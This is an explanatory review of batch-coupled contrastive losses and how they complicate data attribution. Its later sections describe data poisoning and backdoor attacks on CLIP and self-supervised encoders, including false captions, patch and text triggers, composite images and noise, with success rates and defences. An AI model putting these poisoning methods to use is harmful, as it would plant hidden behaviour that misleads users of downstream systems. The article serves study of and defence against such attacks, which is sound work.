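# Batch-coupled training losses: data poisoning, data attribution and auditing

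## How a loss ties together the examples in a batch

A batch-coupled loss is a training objective in which the effect of one example depends on the other examples processed with it. Developers use such losses to train most systems that match pictures with text, many search tools that look up documents by meaning, and some of the language models that learn by reinforcement. These losses make it harder for attackers, defenders and auditors to determine how a given piece of data affected the model.

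A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses a loss, a formula whose value is high when the outputs are bad and low when they are good. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program repeatedly moves the parameters a small step the opposite way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, η is the step size and L is the loss. Datasets contain millions or billions of examples, too many to process at every step, so each step computes the gradient only on a small random subset, called a batch or mini-batch.

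Anyone who can add to the training data can add to those gradients. Poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by inserting or altering training data. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning, and it appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured patch in the corner of a photograph. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Researchers score these attacks by attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs.

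The usual measure of how a single example, poisoned or not, affects a model is the leave-one-out effect, the difference between the model trained with the example and the model retrained without it. Retraining a large model for every example takes far too much compute, so much of the research on data attribution looks for approximations that need less.

### Losses that split into separate terms, and losses that do not

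Most textbook losses are decomposable. They are sums of terms, each of which depends on one training example only:

L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the i-th example. An image classifier trained with a penalty for each photograph it misclassifies has a loss of this form. Removing example i deletes one term and leaves the others unchanged. The example's gradient, ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ), depends on the example and the current parameters, not on the other examples in the batch. Because the loss is a sum over examples, the average gradient on a random batch equals, in expectation, the average gradient on the whole dataset.

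None of this holds when a term involves several examples at once. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) gives Cox regression, a 1972 method for analysing survival times, as one example. For each patient who died, the loss has a term comparing that patient with all the patients still at risk at that moment. A patient who lived long therefore appears in the terms of many who died earlier. No term belongs to that patient alone, and deleting the patient's record changes every term in which the patient appears.

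Papers often call such losses "non-decomposable". Deng and colleagues formally define a non-decomposable loss as one that depends on which examples are present, a definition that includes decomposable losses as a special case. "Batch-coupled" here refers only to losses in which an example's term or gradient depends on the other examples in its batch or group.

### The gradient of the standard contrastive loss

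The best-studied batch-coupled losses are contrastive. They train a model to place matching items close together and mismatched items far apart. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, this way on pairs of images and captions. One encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length one, and a second encoder does the same for each caption. The similarity sᵢⱼ is the dot product of image i's embedding with caption j's.

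A batch holds B such pairs. The right answer for image i is caption i, and the other B − 1 captions serve as wrong answers, called in-batch negatives. Using them takes little extra computation, since the encoder has to process those captions for their own pairs anyway. Nobody checks that they are wrong, and another photograph's caption may describe image i quite well. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* that the assumption that these negatives are wrong is "usually noisy and imperfect".

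The standard loss for the task, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It is the ordinary classification loss for a multiple-choice question whose options are the items in the batch. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true partner:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

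Lᵢ = −log pᵢᵢ

The positive number τ is the temperature. The denominator sums over every caption in the batch, so each pair's loss depends on every other pair.

The gradient takes three lines. First, write the logarithm out as Lᵢ = −sᵢᵢ/τ + log Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ). The first part has slope −1/τ with respect to the true similarity sᵢᵢ and slope zero with respect to the others. The second part has slope pᵢⱼ/τ with respect to each sᵢⱼ, the true one included. Adding the parts and applying the chain rule gives

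∇Lᵢ = (1/τ) [ (pᵢᵢ − 1) ∇sᵢᵢ + Σ(j≠i) pᵢⱼ ∇sᵢⱼ ]

The gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the pairwise similarities. The true pair has weight pᵢᵢ − 1, which is negative, so a training step raises its similarity. Each negative has weight pᵢⱼ, which is positive, so a step lowers its similarity. The weights in a row add up to zero, so the weight on the true pair is equal in size to the total weight on the negatives.

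Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2025), in *Differentially Private Optimization for Non-Decomposable Objective Functions*, prove that any loss computed from a batch's similarities has a gradient of the same form as InfoNCE's. The gradient is a double sum over pairs, and only the weights differ between losses.

### A batch of three

This example uses three image–caption pairs and only the image-to-text direction of the loss, which CLIP averages with a text-to-image direction of the same form. After division by the temperature, the similarities to captions 1, 2 and 3 are (2, 1, 0) for image 1, (1, 2, 0) for image 2 and (0, 0, 2) for image 3. Each image matches its own caption best. Images 1 and 2 also somewhat resemble each other's captions, while pair 3 is unrelated to the other two.

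For image 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Removing pair 3 lowers the denominator to 10.107 and raises the two remaining probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269.

| Similarity in image 1's row | Weight with all three pairs | Weight without pair 3 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁₁ (true caption) | −0.335 | −0.269 |
| s₁₂ | +0.245 | +0.269 |
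| s₁₃ | +0.090 | no such term |

The gradient for image 1 changed even though the image, its caption and the model stayed the same. As expected, the push away from caption 3 disappeared. The pull towards the true caption also weakened by a fifth, and the push away from caption 2 grew by a tenth, although neither of those similarities involves pair 3.

The loss values show the same effect. With three pairs, the total loss is 1.055. Pair 3's own term contributes 0.240, but deleting the pair lowers the total by 0.428. Counting only that term would therefore capture little more than half of pair 3's effect on the batch's loss and miss the two smaller changes in the rows of images 1 and 2. In the general identity given by Kong and colleagues, the change in a batch's gradient when one record is removed equals that record's own gradient plus the changes in the gradients of all the others. The same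 identity determines sensitivity, the most that one record can change a batch gradient.

### Temperature and hard negatives

Temperature controls how the pushes are divided among the negatives. In the example, image 1 pushes caption 2 away about 2.7 times as hard as caption 3. Halving the temperature doubles every scaled similarity and raises this ratio to 7.4. Halving the temperature again raises it to 55.

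Negatives that closely resemble the right answer are called hard negatives, and they receive most of the loss's push. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the weight of any single negative: (1/τ)·exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the margin by which the true partner beats it. With τ = 0.07, the starting value in CLIP's pre-training, a negative that trails by 0.1 can have a weight of up to 3.4. Lowering τ to 0.01 reduces that bound to 0.005. For a very hard negative, which trails by only 0.01, the same change raises the bound from 12 to 37.

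Wang and colleagues trained a finished CLIP model for one more pass over three million web images, in batches of 1,024, using only the contrastive loss. They then measured its zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy at classifying images by comparing them with class names, on twelve datasets. With the temperature τ at 0.07, accuracy fell from 61.82 to 57.90 per cent; with τ at 0.01, it rose to 62.90 per cent. They argue that the higher temperature spreads gradient over pairs the model already gets right, and so overwrites what it had learned. Temperature also matters for attribution. When it is low, an example's gradient depends heavily on one or two near neighbours and hardly at all on most of the batch, so the example's effect can change sharply with the presence of a single similar item.

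Random batches rarely contain many hard negatives, and these become rarer as the model improves, so search engineers look for them deliberately. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares results on MS MARCO, a benchmark of web search questions, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right passage appears nearer the top of the first ten results. In-batch negatives alone give 0.261. Adding passages that share keywords with the question, picked once before training, gives 0.299. A method called ANCE reaches 0.330 by periodically searching the whole collection with the current model and using the wrong passages it ranks highest as negatives. With ANCE, an example's partners depend on the state of the model, and so indirectly on all the data that came before.

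Mining can also select correct answers as negatives, and training then pushes the model away from them. The survey cites an estimate from the work on RocketQA, another retrieval system, that 70 per cent of the top-ranked passages without a "relevant" label are actually relevant. This can happen without anyone intending harm, but it affects the parameters much as a mislabelled poison would.

### Partners from earlier batches

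In the plain scheme, all the negatives come from the current batch, so hardware memory limits their number. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, a method that separates the number of negatives from the batch size. MoCo learns from images without captions, and each true pair consists of two random crops of one photograph. One encoder processes the first crop, called the query, and a second encoder processes the other, called the key. After each training step, MoCo adds the batch's keys to a queue and discards the oldest keys in the queue. The queue supplies the negatives for later batches.

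Stored keys go stale, because the encoder that produced them keeps changing. MoCo slows that change down. Training adjusts only the query encoder's parameters θ_q directly, and the key encoder follows at a distance:

θ_k ← m·θ_k + (1 − m)·θ_q

With m = 0.999, the key encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards the query encoder at each step. He et al. found that this worked much better than m = 0.9, and that copying the query encoder gave poor results. An older design, which stored one embedding for every image in the dataset and updated it only when that image next appeared in a batch, scored 2.6 percentage points lower on ImageNet classification.

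A queue extends the coupling across training steps. If it holds 65,536 keys and adds 256 per step, an image keeps serving as a negative for 256 steps after its own batch. No gradient flows back into the stored keys, so the influence runs only from the stored image to the later batches. Removing the image from the dataset would still change all of those later steps.

### Other losses of the same kind

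The triplet loss is the smallest contrastive loss. It compares an anchor a with one positive p and one negative n:

ℓ = max(0, s(a,n) − s(a,p) + m)

The engineer chooses the margin m, which is a constant. Once the positive beats the negative by more than m, the loss and its gradient are both zero. Whether a true pair changes the model at a given step therefore depends on which negative it is compared with in the batch.

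The pairwise sigmoid loss, which Zhai and colleagues introduced with their model SigLIP, does away with the softmax. It asks a separate yes-or-no question about every combination of image and caption:

L = (1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−zᵢⱼ(t·sᵢⱼ + b)))

The label zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and training adjusts the scale t and the offset b along with the model's other parameters. The loss has no shared denominator, so removing pair 3 from the batch of three would delete the terms that contain image 3 or caption 3 and, apart from the factor 1/B, leave the weight on every other similarity unchanged. Zhai and colleagues describe the loss as processing every image–text pair independently. This is true of each combination of an image and a caption, but the loss is not decomposable over examples. The milder form of coupling remains, because image 1 is pushed away from caption 3 only if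 pair 3 is in the batch.

Ranking losses work on lists. ListMLE, a widely used listwise loss, treats the correct ranking y₁, y₂, …, yₖ of the items for a query as a series of choices:

ℓ = −Σⱼ [ f(yⱼ) − log Σₗ exp f(l) ]

Here f is the model's score, and the inner sum runs over the items not already placed in ranks 1 to j − 1. Each step is a softmax like the one in InfoNCE, over a shrinking set of candidates. As Deng and colleagues point out, the loss decomposes over queries but not over items. This makes it easier to audit the effect of a query than the effect of a web page, which can appear in the lists of thousands of queries.

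Trimmed and top-k losses sort the examples by how badly the model does on them. With the individual losses in order from the lowest, ℓ₍₁₎, to the highest, ℓ₍ₙ₎, they are

trimmed: (ℓ₍₁₎ + … + ℓ₍ₖ₎)/k

top-k: (ℓ₍ₙ₋ₖ₊₁₎ + … + ℓ₍ₙ₎)/k

Engineers use trimming to ignore examples that look corrupt, and top-k losses to concentrate on difficult ones. An example inside the selected set contributes the same gradient as it would under a decomposable loss, up to the constant 1/k, but whether it gets into the set depends on the other examples.

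Reinforcement learning for language models supplies the last family. The program samples several completions of one prompt, gives each a reward rᵢ, and computes a group-relative advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The update raises the probability of completions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to Aᵢ. Suppose one completion out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.433, and the successful completion has an advantage of 1.73. If a second completion also succeeds, the first one's advantage falls to 1.00, even though its text and reward haven't changed.

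### Where an example's partners come from

How an example's partners were chosen matters a good deal to an auditor. A ranking dataset records which items compete for each query, and the loss is a fixed function of the dataset. Removing an item therefore has a definite meaning, even if the result takes effort to work out.

In-batch negatives are drawn at random. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (2023) treats choosing a batch as selecting from all subsets of size B in a dataset of N examples. A dataset of just 100 pairs allows about 17 trillion batches of ten. An example's gradient is therefore a random quantity that depends on the other examples in its batch. Two training runs on identical data can have the same parameters at a given step and still give the same example different gradients, because they drew different batches. The gradient of a completion in reinforcement learning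 also depends on a random set of companions, but the model itself generates them.

Batch normalisation couples examples during the forward pass, before the loss is computed. It rescales each example's internal activations by the mean and variance of the batch, so even a decomposable loss yields gradients that depend on the rest of the batch. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that information leaking this way let their network reach a low loss without learning useful features, and they fixed the problem by shuffling examples between processors.

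### Why the size of the batch matters

CLIP's training used batches of 32,768 pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). SimCLR, Google's image-only method, used batches of up to 8,192 images (*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, 2020). Each image appears in two versions, so each true pair has 16,382 negatives at that size. Small batches make the gradient of a decomposable loss noisy but leave it right on average, whereas they bias the gradient of InfoNCE.

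Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning*, trace the error to the denominator. Their goal is to minimize a loss that compares each example with every other example in the dataset. After rescaling, a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the large sum in the denominator. But the gradient contains the reciprocal of that sum, and the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average. Suppose the three pairs in the earlier batch are the whole dataset, and we estimate image 1's denominator from a single random negative, counted twice. The estimate is 12.83 with caption 2 and 9.39 with caption 3, and their average, 11.11, is correct. The corresponding probabilities on the true caption are 0.576 and 0.787, which average 0.682 instead of the correct 0.665, and more training steps would not remove this discrepancy.

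Yuan and colleagues show that after T steps of SimCLR's training method, the squared size of the remaining gradient is at most of order 1/(ηT) + η + 1/B. Longer training with smaller steps shrinks the first two terms, but only a larger batch shrinks the third. This upper bound allows for a gradient error of order 1/√B but doesn't prove that training must suffer one. The evidence for that comes from experiments, which support it fairly well. The researchers' proposed fix, SogCLR, keeps a running estimate of each example's denominator from one visit to the next. With batches of 256, it reached 69.4 per cent on ImageNet in a test that trains a simple classifier on the finished features, while SimCLR needed batches of 8,192 to reach 69.3. In *Why do we need large batch sizes in contrastive learning?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also attribute the need for large batches to biased gradients,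 which they trace to the loss being non-decomposable. Their correction outperformed a strong version of MoCo while using about half the batch size.

*On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a second account, based on the geometry of the finished embeddings. It proves that training on the full dataset at once, if it reaches the optimum, leaves all mismatched pairs equally far apart. If the dataset is split into fixed batches, the average separation stays the same, but the spread around it grows as the batches shrink. Items that shared a batch end up further apart than items that never did, so on this account batch composition leaves a trace in the model that can be measured after training. The paper also proves that a given negative gets a stronger push in a smaller batch, as caption 2 did above when its weight rose from 0.245 to 0.269.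 In its tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with randomly drawn batches, the variance of negative similarities fell from 0.165 at a batch size of 32 to 0.140 at 512.

The number of negatives also matters statistically. In earlier theory, error bounds got worse as negatives were added, although results in practice got better. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) resolves this contradiction by splitting the error into two parts. One comes from having only n true pairs, the other from comparing each with only m negatives. When all examples share one pool of negatives, as in CLIP, the bound is of order 1/√m + 1/√n. More negatives help until 1/√m is small beside 1/√n, after which only more true pairs help. The researchers trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million pairs, with pools of negatives from 1 to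 100 per cent of that size. Accuracy rose with pool size, then levelled off at a pool size that grew with n.

The benefit of larger batches also levels off. Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million examples and found that 32,000 was enough. When they trained both encoders from scratch, the sigmoid loss performed best at 32,000 and the softmax loss at 98,000, and both performed worse at 307,000. *Breaking the Memory Barrier* (2024) also reports that performance fell at extremely large batch sizes, though this may be partly because the learning rate stayed the same throughout.

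It is still unclear how much of the benefit of a large batch comes from its extra negatives. The literature review in *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) cites work in which as few as two negatives per example gave better results, which suggests that large batches help for some other reason. It also notes that wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, takes its negatives from within the same recording, so a larger batch adds none. Wang and colleagues found that with a temperature of 0.01, their further training improved CLIP at every batch size from 128 to 2,048. Earlier work had blamed small batches when further training made CLIP worse, so some apparent effects of batch size may be due to temperature.

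A larger batch also dilutes each example's influence. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) notes that a larger batch is more likely to contain a hard negative. But when *Concrete Jungle* (2026) tested captions that differ from the true one in a small, important detail, the hard negative's push fell from more than 32 per cent of the pull on the true pair at a batch size of 256 to less than 20 per cent at 1,024. Returning to the smaller batch restored the hard negative's share but made the model worse, by 2.16 per cent on general visual tasks and 1.18 per cent on the fine distinctions that the hard negatives were meant to teach.

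## Poisoned pairs in contrastive pre-training

Contrastive training uses no labels, but an attacker can influence which items count as a true pair. InfoNCE pulls the two members of every true pair together, and the training program accepts whatever pairs the dataset supplies, whether an image with the caption published beside it or two crops of one photograph. Anyone who puts a false pair on a website that a crawler visits can therefore plant an association in the encoder. That association can carry over to classifiers and search tools built on the encoder.

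Attackers can poison pairs with false captions, composite images or faint noise. These attacks work mainly because the loss pulls the two members of each positive pair together. They don't need the coupling between examples, although coupling changes how strongly a poisoned pair affects the model at a given training step.

### False captions

Carlini and Terzis published the first such attack on image–text models in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). In its simpler form, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one photograph, say as "basketball". The attacker adds copies of the photograph to the dataset, each with a different caption about basketball. To get the captions, the attacker can search the dataset for that word or fill in the 80 sentence templates that CLIP uses to classify images, which gives captions such as "a photo of a basketball". Dataset builders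 often delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

The attacker pairs one image with many different captions because only a change to the image's embedding helps this attacker. Training can make an image and a caption more similar by moving either embedding or both. It might move only the caption's embedding if there were a single caption, but when many captions share one image, moving the image's embedding is easier.

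In the backdoor version, the attacker adds the same small patch to many different photographs and pairs them with captions about the target class. The photographs have only the patch in common, so the encoder learns to associate the patch with the class. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels on images of 224 by 224, less than 1 per cent of the area.

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. For the targeted attack, they chose random photographs and random wrong classes from the 1,000 in ImageNet. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, the model assigned the photograph to the chosen class 40 per cent of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The backdoor attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time with 300 patched images, or 0.01 per cent of the data. In a backdoored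 model, two unrelated images with the patch had a typical similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images.

These percentages can mislead, because the number of poisons seems to matter more than their share of the data. When Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset's size, 300 patched images worked as well among 3 million examples as among 50,000. With 75 patched images, the attack weakened only once the dataset exceeded a million examples. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time. To save computing time, the researchers measured the similarity of patched images in these tests instead of the attack success rate.

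In the batch of three from the previous section, image 1 had scaled similarities of 2, 1 and 0 to the three captions. Suppose an attacker has paired image 1 with caption 3, and caption 1 is in the batch as another image's partner. The gradient then pulls image 1 toward the false caption with a weight of −0.910, which is stronger than the −0.335 on the true caption in the honest batch. It also pushes image 1 away from caption 1, the correct description, with a weight of 0.665. The pull creates the false association, and the push strengthens the attack if the batch happens to contain a correct description of the image.

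A supervised classifier with the same three scores and a wrong label would produce the same weights, because its loss applies the same softmax to a fixed list of classes. But the correct class is always on the classifier's list, while a correct description is only sometimes in the batch. A false caption's effect on training therefore varies with its batch. The attack would work without that variation, and Carlini and Terzis's results don't show how much it matters, because they used batches of 1,024 throughout.

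They contrast their poisoning rates with the 1 per cent or so that earlier backdoor attacks on supervised classifiers needed. That comparison overstates the effect of the contrastive loss. The supervised attacks were "clean-label", meaning that every poisoned image had to keep a correct label, whereas a false caption is effectively a wrong label. Some of the gap may therefore come from the attacker's greater freedom. A clearer, practical difference is that people check the labels in many supervised datasets, but nobody reads the captions in a web crawl. The contrastive attacker's job is harder in one respect, because the poison controls only the image's embedding, not the class that a later classifier assigns to it.

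### Two photographs in one image

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) creates false pairs for models that train on images alone, where there are no captions to falsify. SimCLR and MoCo train on pairs of random crops from the same image, on the assumption that both crops show the same thing. The attacker joins a target image, such as a stop sign, to a reference image from the wrong class, such as a speed-limit sign, side by side or one above the other. When one crop falls on the stop sign and the other on the speed-limit sign, training treats the two signs as a true pair.

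Ideally, the attacker would choose the poisons so that the encoder trained on them gives the target and reference images similar embeddings. That is one optimisation problem inside another, and solving it directly would mean differentiating through the whole training run, on a dataset the attacker has never seen. Composite images avoid this calculation because ordinary training already maximises the similarity of two crops of the same image.

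Liu and colleagues added 500 composites to the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, a rate of 1 per cent, and trained an encoder with SimCLR. They then built classifiers on the encoder using clean, labelled data. The classifiers assigned the target image to the attacker's chosen class in eight of ten trials on everyday objects, nine of ten on face masks and five of ten on satellite images. The average similarity between target and reference images rose from 0.183 to 0.689. Liu and colleagues also adapted Witches' Brew, a leading attack on supervised classifiers, to the same task, and it succeeded in at most one trial in ten.

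PoisonedEncoder relies only on the attraction between positive pairs, and the attacker doesn't need to know the negatives or even the loss function. Its success rate was 0.8 at batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024. This is the most direct evidence that the attack doesn't depend on coupling, although ten trials per setting could easily miss a moderate difference. The attack also worked on MoCo, with success rates of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on a second dataset.

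The defences that Liu and colleagues tried all had costs or gaps:

- Training without random crops reduced the success rate to 0.1, but it also cut the accuracy of the resulting classifier from 71.5 to 39.1 per cent.
- Splitting the data into 100 small samples, training an encoder on each and taking a majority vote stopped the attack completely, but accuracy fell to 43.1 per cent.
- Grouping similar images before training exposed the composites until the attacker cropped the two photographs slightly before joining them.
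- Further training on clean images weakened the attack without hurting accuracy, but someone has to collect a large set of images known to be clean.

### Noise that makes the loss too easy

*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) introduces Contrastive Poisoning, which aims to ruin the encoder for every use instead of planting one association. The attacker alters existing examples, by default all of them, and adds none. Each pixel value changes by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This takes much more control over the training data than slipping a few pairs into a web crawl. In practice the attacker would often be a data owner who wants to publish images while making them useless for unauthorised training.

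The attacker chooses a noise pattern δ(x) for each image x by solving

min over θ and δ of E[ L(f_θ; {xᵢ + δ(xᵢ)}) ]

Here f_θ is an encoder, L is the contrastive loss on a batch, and E is the average over random batches. Ordinary training minimises the loss over θ, while the attacker minimises it over both θ and the noise. The attacker alternates between training an encoder on the noisy images and adjusting the noise to lower the loss further. The finished noise lets an encoder match two crops of an image without learning what the image shows. The attacker also computes gradients through cropping and colour changes so that the noise still works after those operations.

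MoCo and BYOL complicate the calculation because they process the two crops with different encoders. The noise affects both:

q = f_θ(a₁(x + δ)),  k = f_m(a₂(x + δ))

The functions a₁ and a₂ are the random crops and colour changes, and f_m is the momentum encoder, the slow-moving copy. By the chain rule,

dL/dδ = (∂L/∂q)(∂q/∂δ) + (∂L/∂k)(∂k/∂δ)

Ordinary training sends no gradient through the momentum encoder. An attacker who copies this practice omits the second term and adjusts the noise as if it had no effect on k. Hao He and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 by training a simple classifier on the finished features. On clean data, MoCo and BYOL both reach about 92 per cent accuracy. Noise computed from the first term alone reduced this to 74.8 per cent for MoCo and 79.9 per cent for BYOL, while noise computed from both terms reduced it to 55.1 and 59.6 per cent.

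SimCLR, which has no momentum encoder, fell further, to 44.9 per cent. The researchers suggest that momentum encoders resist the noise better because it has to make two crops look alike through two different networks. Their results support this only in part. With the strongest noise on CIFAR-100, SimCLR lost 43.7 percentage points and MoCo lost almost as much (43.4), while BYOL lost only 26.1.

To find out which part of the loss the noise exploits, they split InfoNCE into alignment, which pulls crops of the same image together, and uniformity, which spreads all the embeddings apart. The noise affected alignment. Two crops of a noisy image had almost identical embeddings, while two crops of the clean version could be far apart. BYOL provides a further test because it learns without explicit negatives, as Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) note in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive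 Learning*. When the attacker used one noise pattern for each class of image, noise generated with BYOL reduced SimCLR to 60.7 per cent, while noise generated with SimCLR itself reduced it only to 68.0. The attack therefore doesn't need repulsion, or the coupling that comes from negatives. Batch normalisation may still couple the examples, and the experiments don't rule out a role for it.

Noise designed to sabotage supervised classifiers does much less harm to contrastive training, the reverse of the comparison for false captions. Such noise, developed by other researchers, reduced a supervised model to 8.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 but left SimCLR at 81.5. It gives the images in each class a shared mark, which a classifier can learn instead of their content, but contrastive training does not use class labels. Contrastive Poisoning also has to cover most of the data. With 80 per cent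 of the images altered, SimCLR scored 72.2 per cent, worse than the 78.6 it reached when trained on the clean 20 per cent alone. The poisoned images did no measurable harm when they made up only 20 per cent of the data.

Hao He and colleagues undid much of the damage with simple processing, randomly deleting pixels during training and filling them in from the rest of the image. This brought SimCLR's accuracy back to between 85.6 and 88.2 per cent. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence for supervised models, reached between 79.3 and 82.3 per cent.

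### Defences that change the pairs

False captions poison CLIP by pulling images towards the wrong text, so the main defences interfere with the pairing of images and captions. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, the first defence designed for the pre-training stage. RoCLIP relies on the similarity of correct pairs rising faster than that of poisoned pairs early in training. Thousands of dog photographs and dog captions pull the model in roughly the same direction, so their similarities rise quickly. The similarity between a photograph of a deer and a caption about trucks rises more slowly because it lacks this reinforcement from other pairs.

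RoCLIP keeps a queue of captions from recent batches. In every third pass over the data, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the queue instead of its own. A clean image usually gets a caption that suits it, while the poisoned deer image rarely gets one about trucks. RoCLIP also crops and recolours images and swaps or deletes words in captions. In a test on a million pairs, it cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75 to 12.5 per cent and that of a backdoor from 78 per cent to zero.

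The random alterations provided much of this protection. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, they alone reduced targeted success from 75 to 12.5 per cent and backdoor success from 42.3 to 0.33 per cent. Rematching the captions alone reduced targeted success to zero and backdoor success to 0.67 per cent. Rematching also couples the training examples more tightly, which matters for attribution. An image's positive now comes from another example, as its negatives already did, so deleting one caption can change another image's partner.

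The same researchers soon found fault with RoCLIP. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, report that, at the settings needed for heavier poisoning, it lowered zero-shot accuracy by an average of 9.7 percentage points over ten datasets. They also found that the early difference between clean and poisoned pairs soon disappears. With 0.01 per cent of the data poisoned, the two became impossible to separate after a single pass. Their second defence, SafeCLIP, therefore tries to remove poisoned pairs before normal training begins:

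1. For five passes, it trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. Similar items cluster together, and no image learns anything from a false caption.
2. It makes one pass with the ordinary CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual step size, just enough to link the two sets of clusters loosely.
3. It fits two bell curves to the similarities of all the pairs and marks a pair as safe if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9.
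4. It applies the CLIP loss only to safe pairs and continues to train on the rest as separate images and captions. After each pass, it updates the safe set and enlarges it by 1 per cent.

On a million pairs, the first safe set held about 11 per cent of the data, and the share of poisoned pairs fell from 0.05 to 0.000375 per cent. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 93.75 per cent to zero, and average accuracy was slightly higher than CLIP's. The second step worked best as a single pass, which left 0.09 per cent of the poisoned pairs in the safe set, compared with 12.3 per cent when the step was omitted and 6.8 per cent when it was repeated.

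CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2023, repairs a finished model instead. It continues training on clean pairs with the CLIP loss, and adds losses that compare images only with images and captions only with captions. This weakens the link between a trigger and its false captions. Yang and colleagues warn against using the same combination of losses on poisoned data. The image-only loss gathers the images with the trigger into a cluster, and the CLIP loss can then link the whole cluster to the false captions.

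### Stronger captions and newer defences

Those defences faced captions that attackers had borrowed with little care. A caption taken from the target class often mentions a background that has little to do with the class, which weakens the association. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) selects captions more carefully. It removes a few words at a time from each candidate to isolate its background, ranks the candidates by how well that background suits the target class, and generates new variants of the best ones. With 35 such captions for each of 24 target images added to a million pairs, the success rate was 95.8 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for an earlier method. The captions also scored as more natural under a language model than the original web text, so a filter for clumsy writing would be unlikely to catch them.

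Yao and colleagues also put triggers in text. They added the sentence "Please return high-quality results." to captions about unrelated subjects and paired these captions with photographs of boats. Afterwards, 98.7 per cent of searches ending with this sentence returned a boat as the first result. This attack also works through attraction, but the trigger is in the query. Cropping and recolouring images weakens visual triggers but leaves a trigger sentence unchanged. RoCLIP reduced this rate only to 91.2 per cent, CleanCLIP to 86.6 and SafeCLIP to 61.0.

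RoCLIP and SafeCLIP represent each whole image and each whole caption by a single embedding, which can miss small inconsistencies. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduce a newer defence, OTCCLIP, which compares patches of the image with individual words. It finds the assignment of all the patches to all the words that has the lowest total mismatch, and uses that total to choose a new caption for each image. In their test on a million pairs, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 93.75 per cent to zero. The matching adds computing time, which they acknowledge could be a problem for very large datasets.

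The older defences did much worse in these later tests than in their designers' own. The table gives the percentage success rate of targeted poisoning on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions.

| Who ran the test | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, introducing RoCLIP | 93.8 | 12.5 | not yet available |
| Yang and colleagues, introducing SafeCLIP | 93.8 | 0 | 0 |
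| Zhang and colleagues | 93.8 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | 95.8 | 70.8 | 64.2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers used only 16 target images, so a single image changes the result by 6.25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues give two different poisoning rates for their targeted attack, 0.05 and 0.5 per cent, and a tenfold difference could explain much of RoCLIP's poor result. Yao and colleagues used better captions. Even so, RoCLIP's range from zero to 70.8 per cent suggests that a good score against one attack does not reliably predict the score against another. In their survey, Kuniyilh and Machacy similarly describe existing defences as largely heuristic and often ineffective against attackers who adapt to them. The tests in these rows also used far fewer pairs than the 400 million used to train CLIP.

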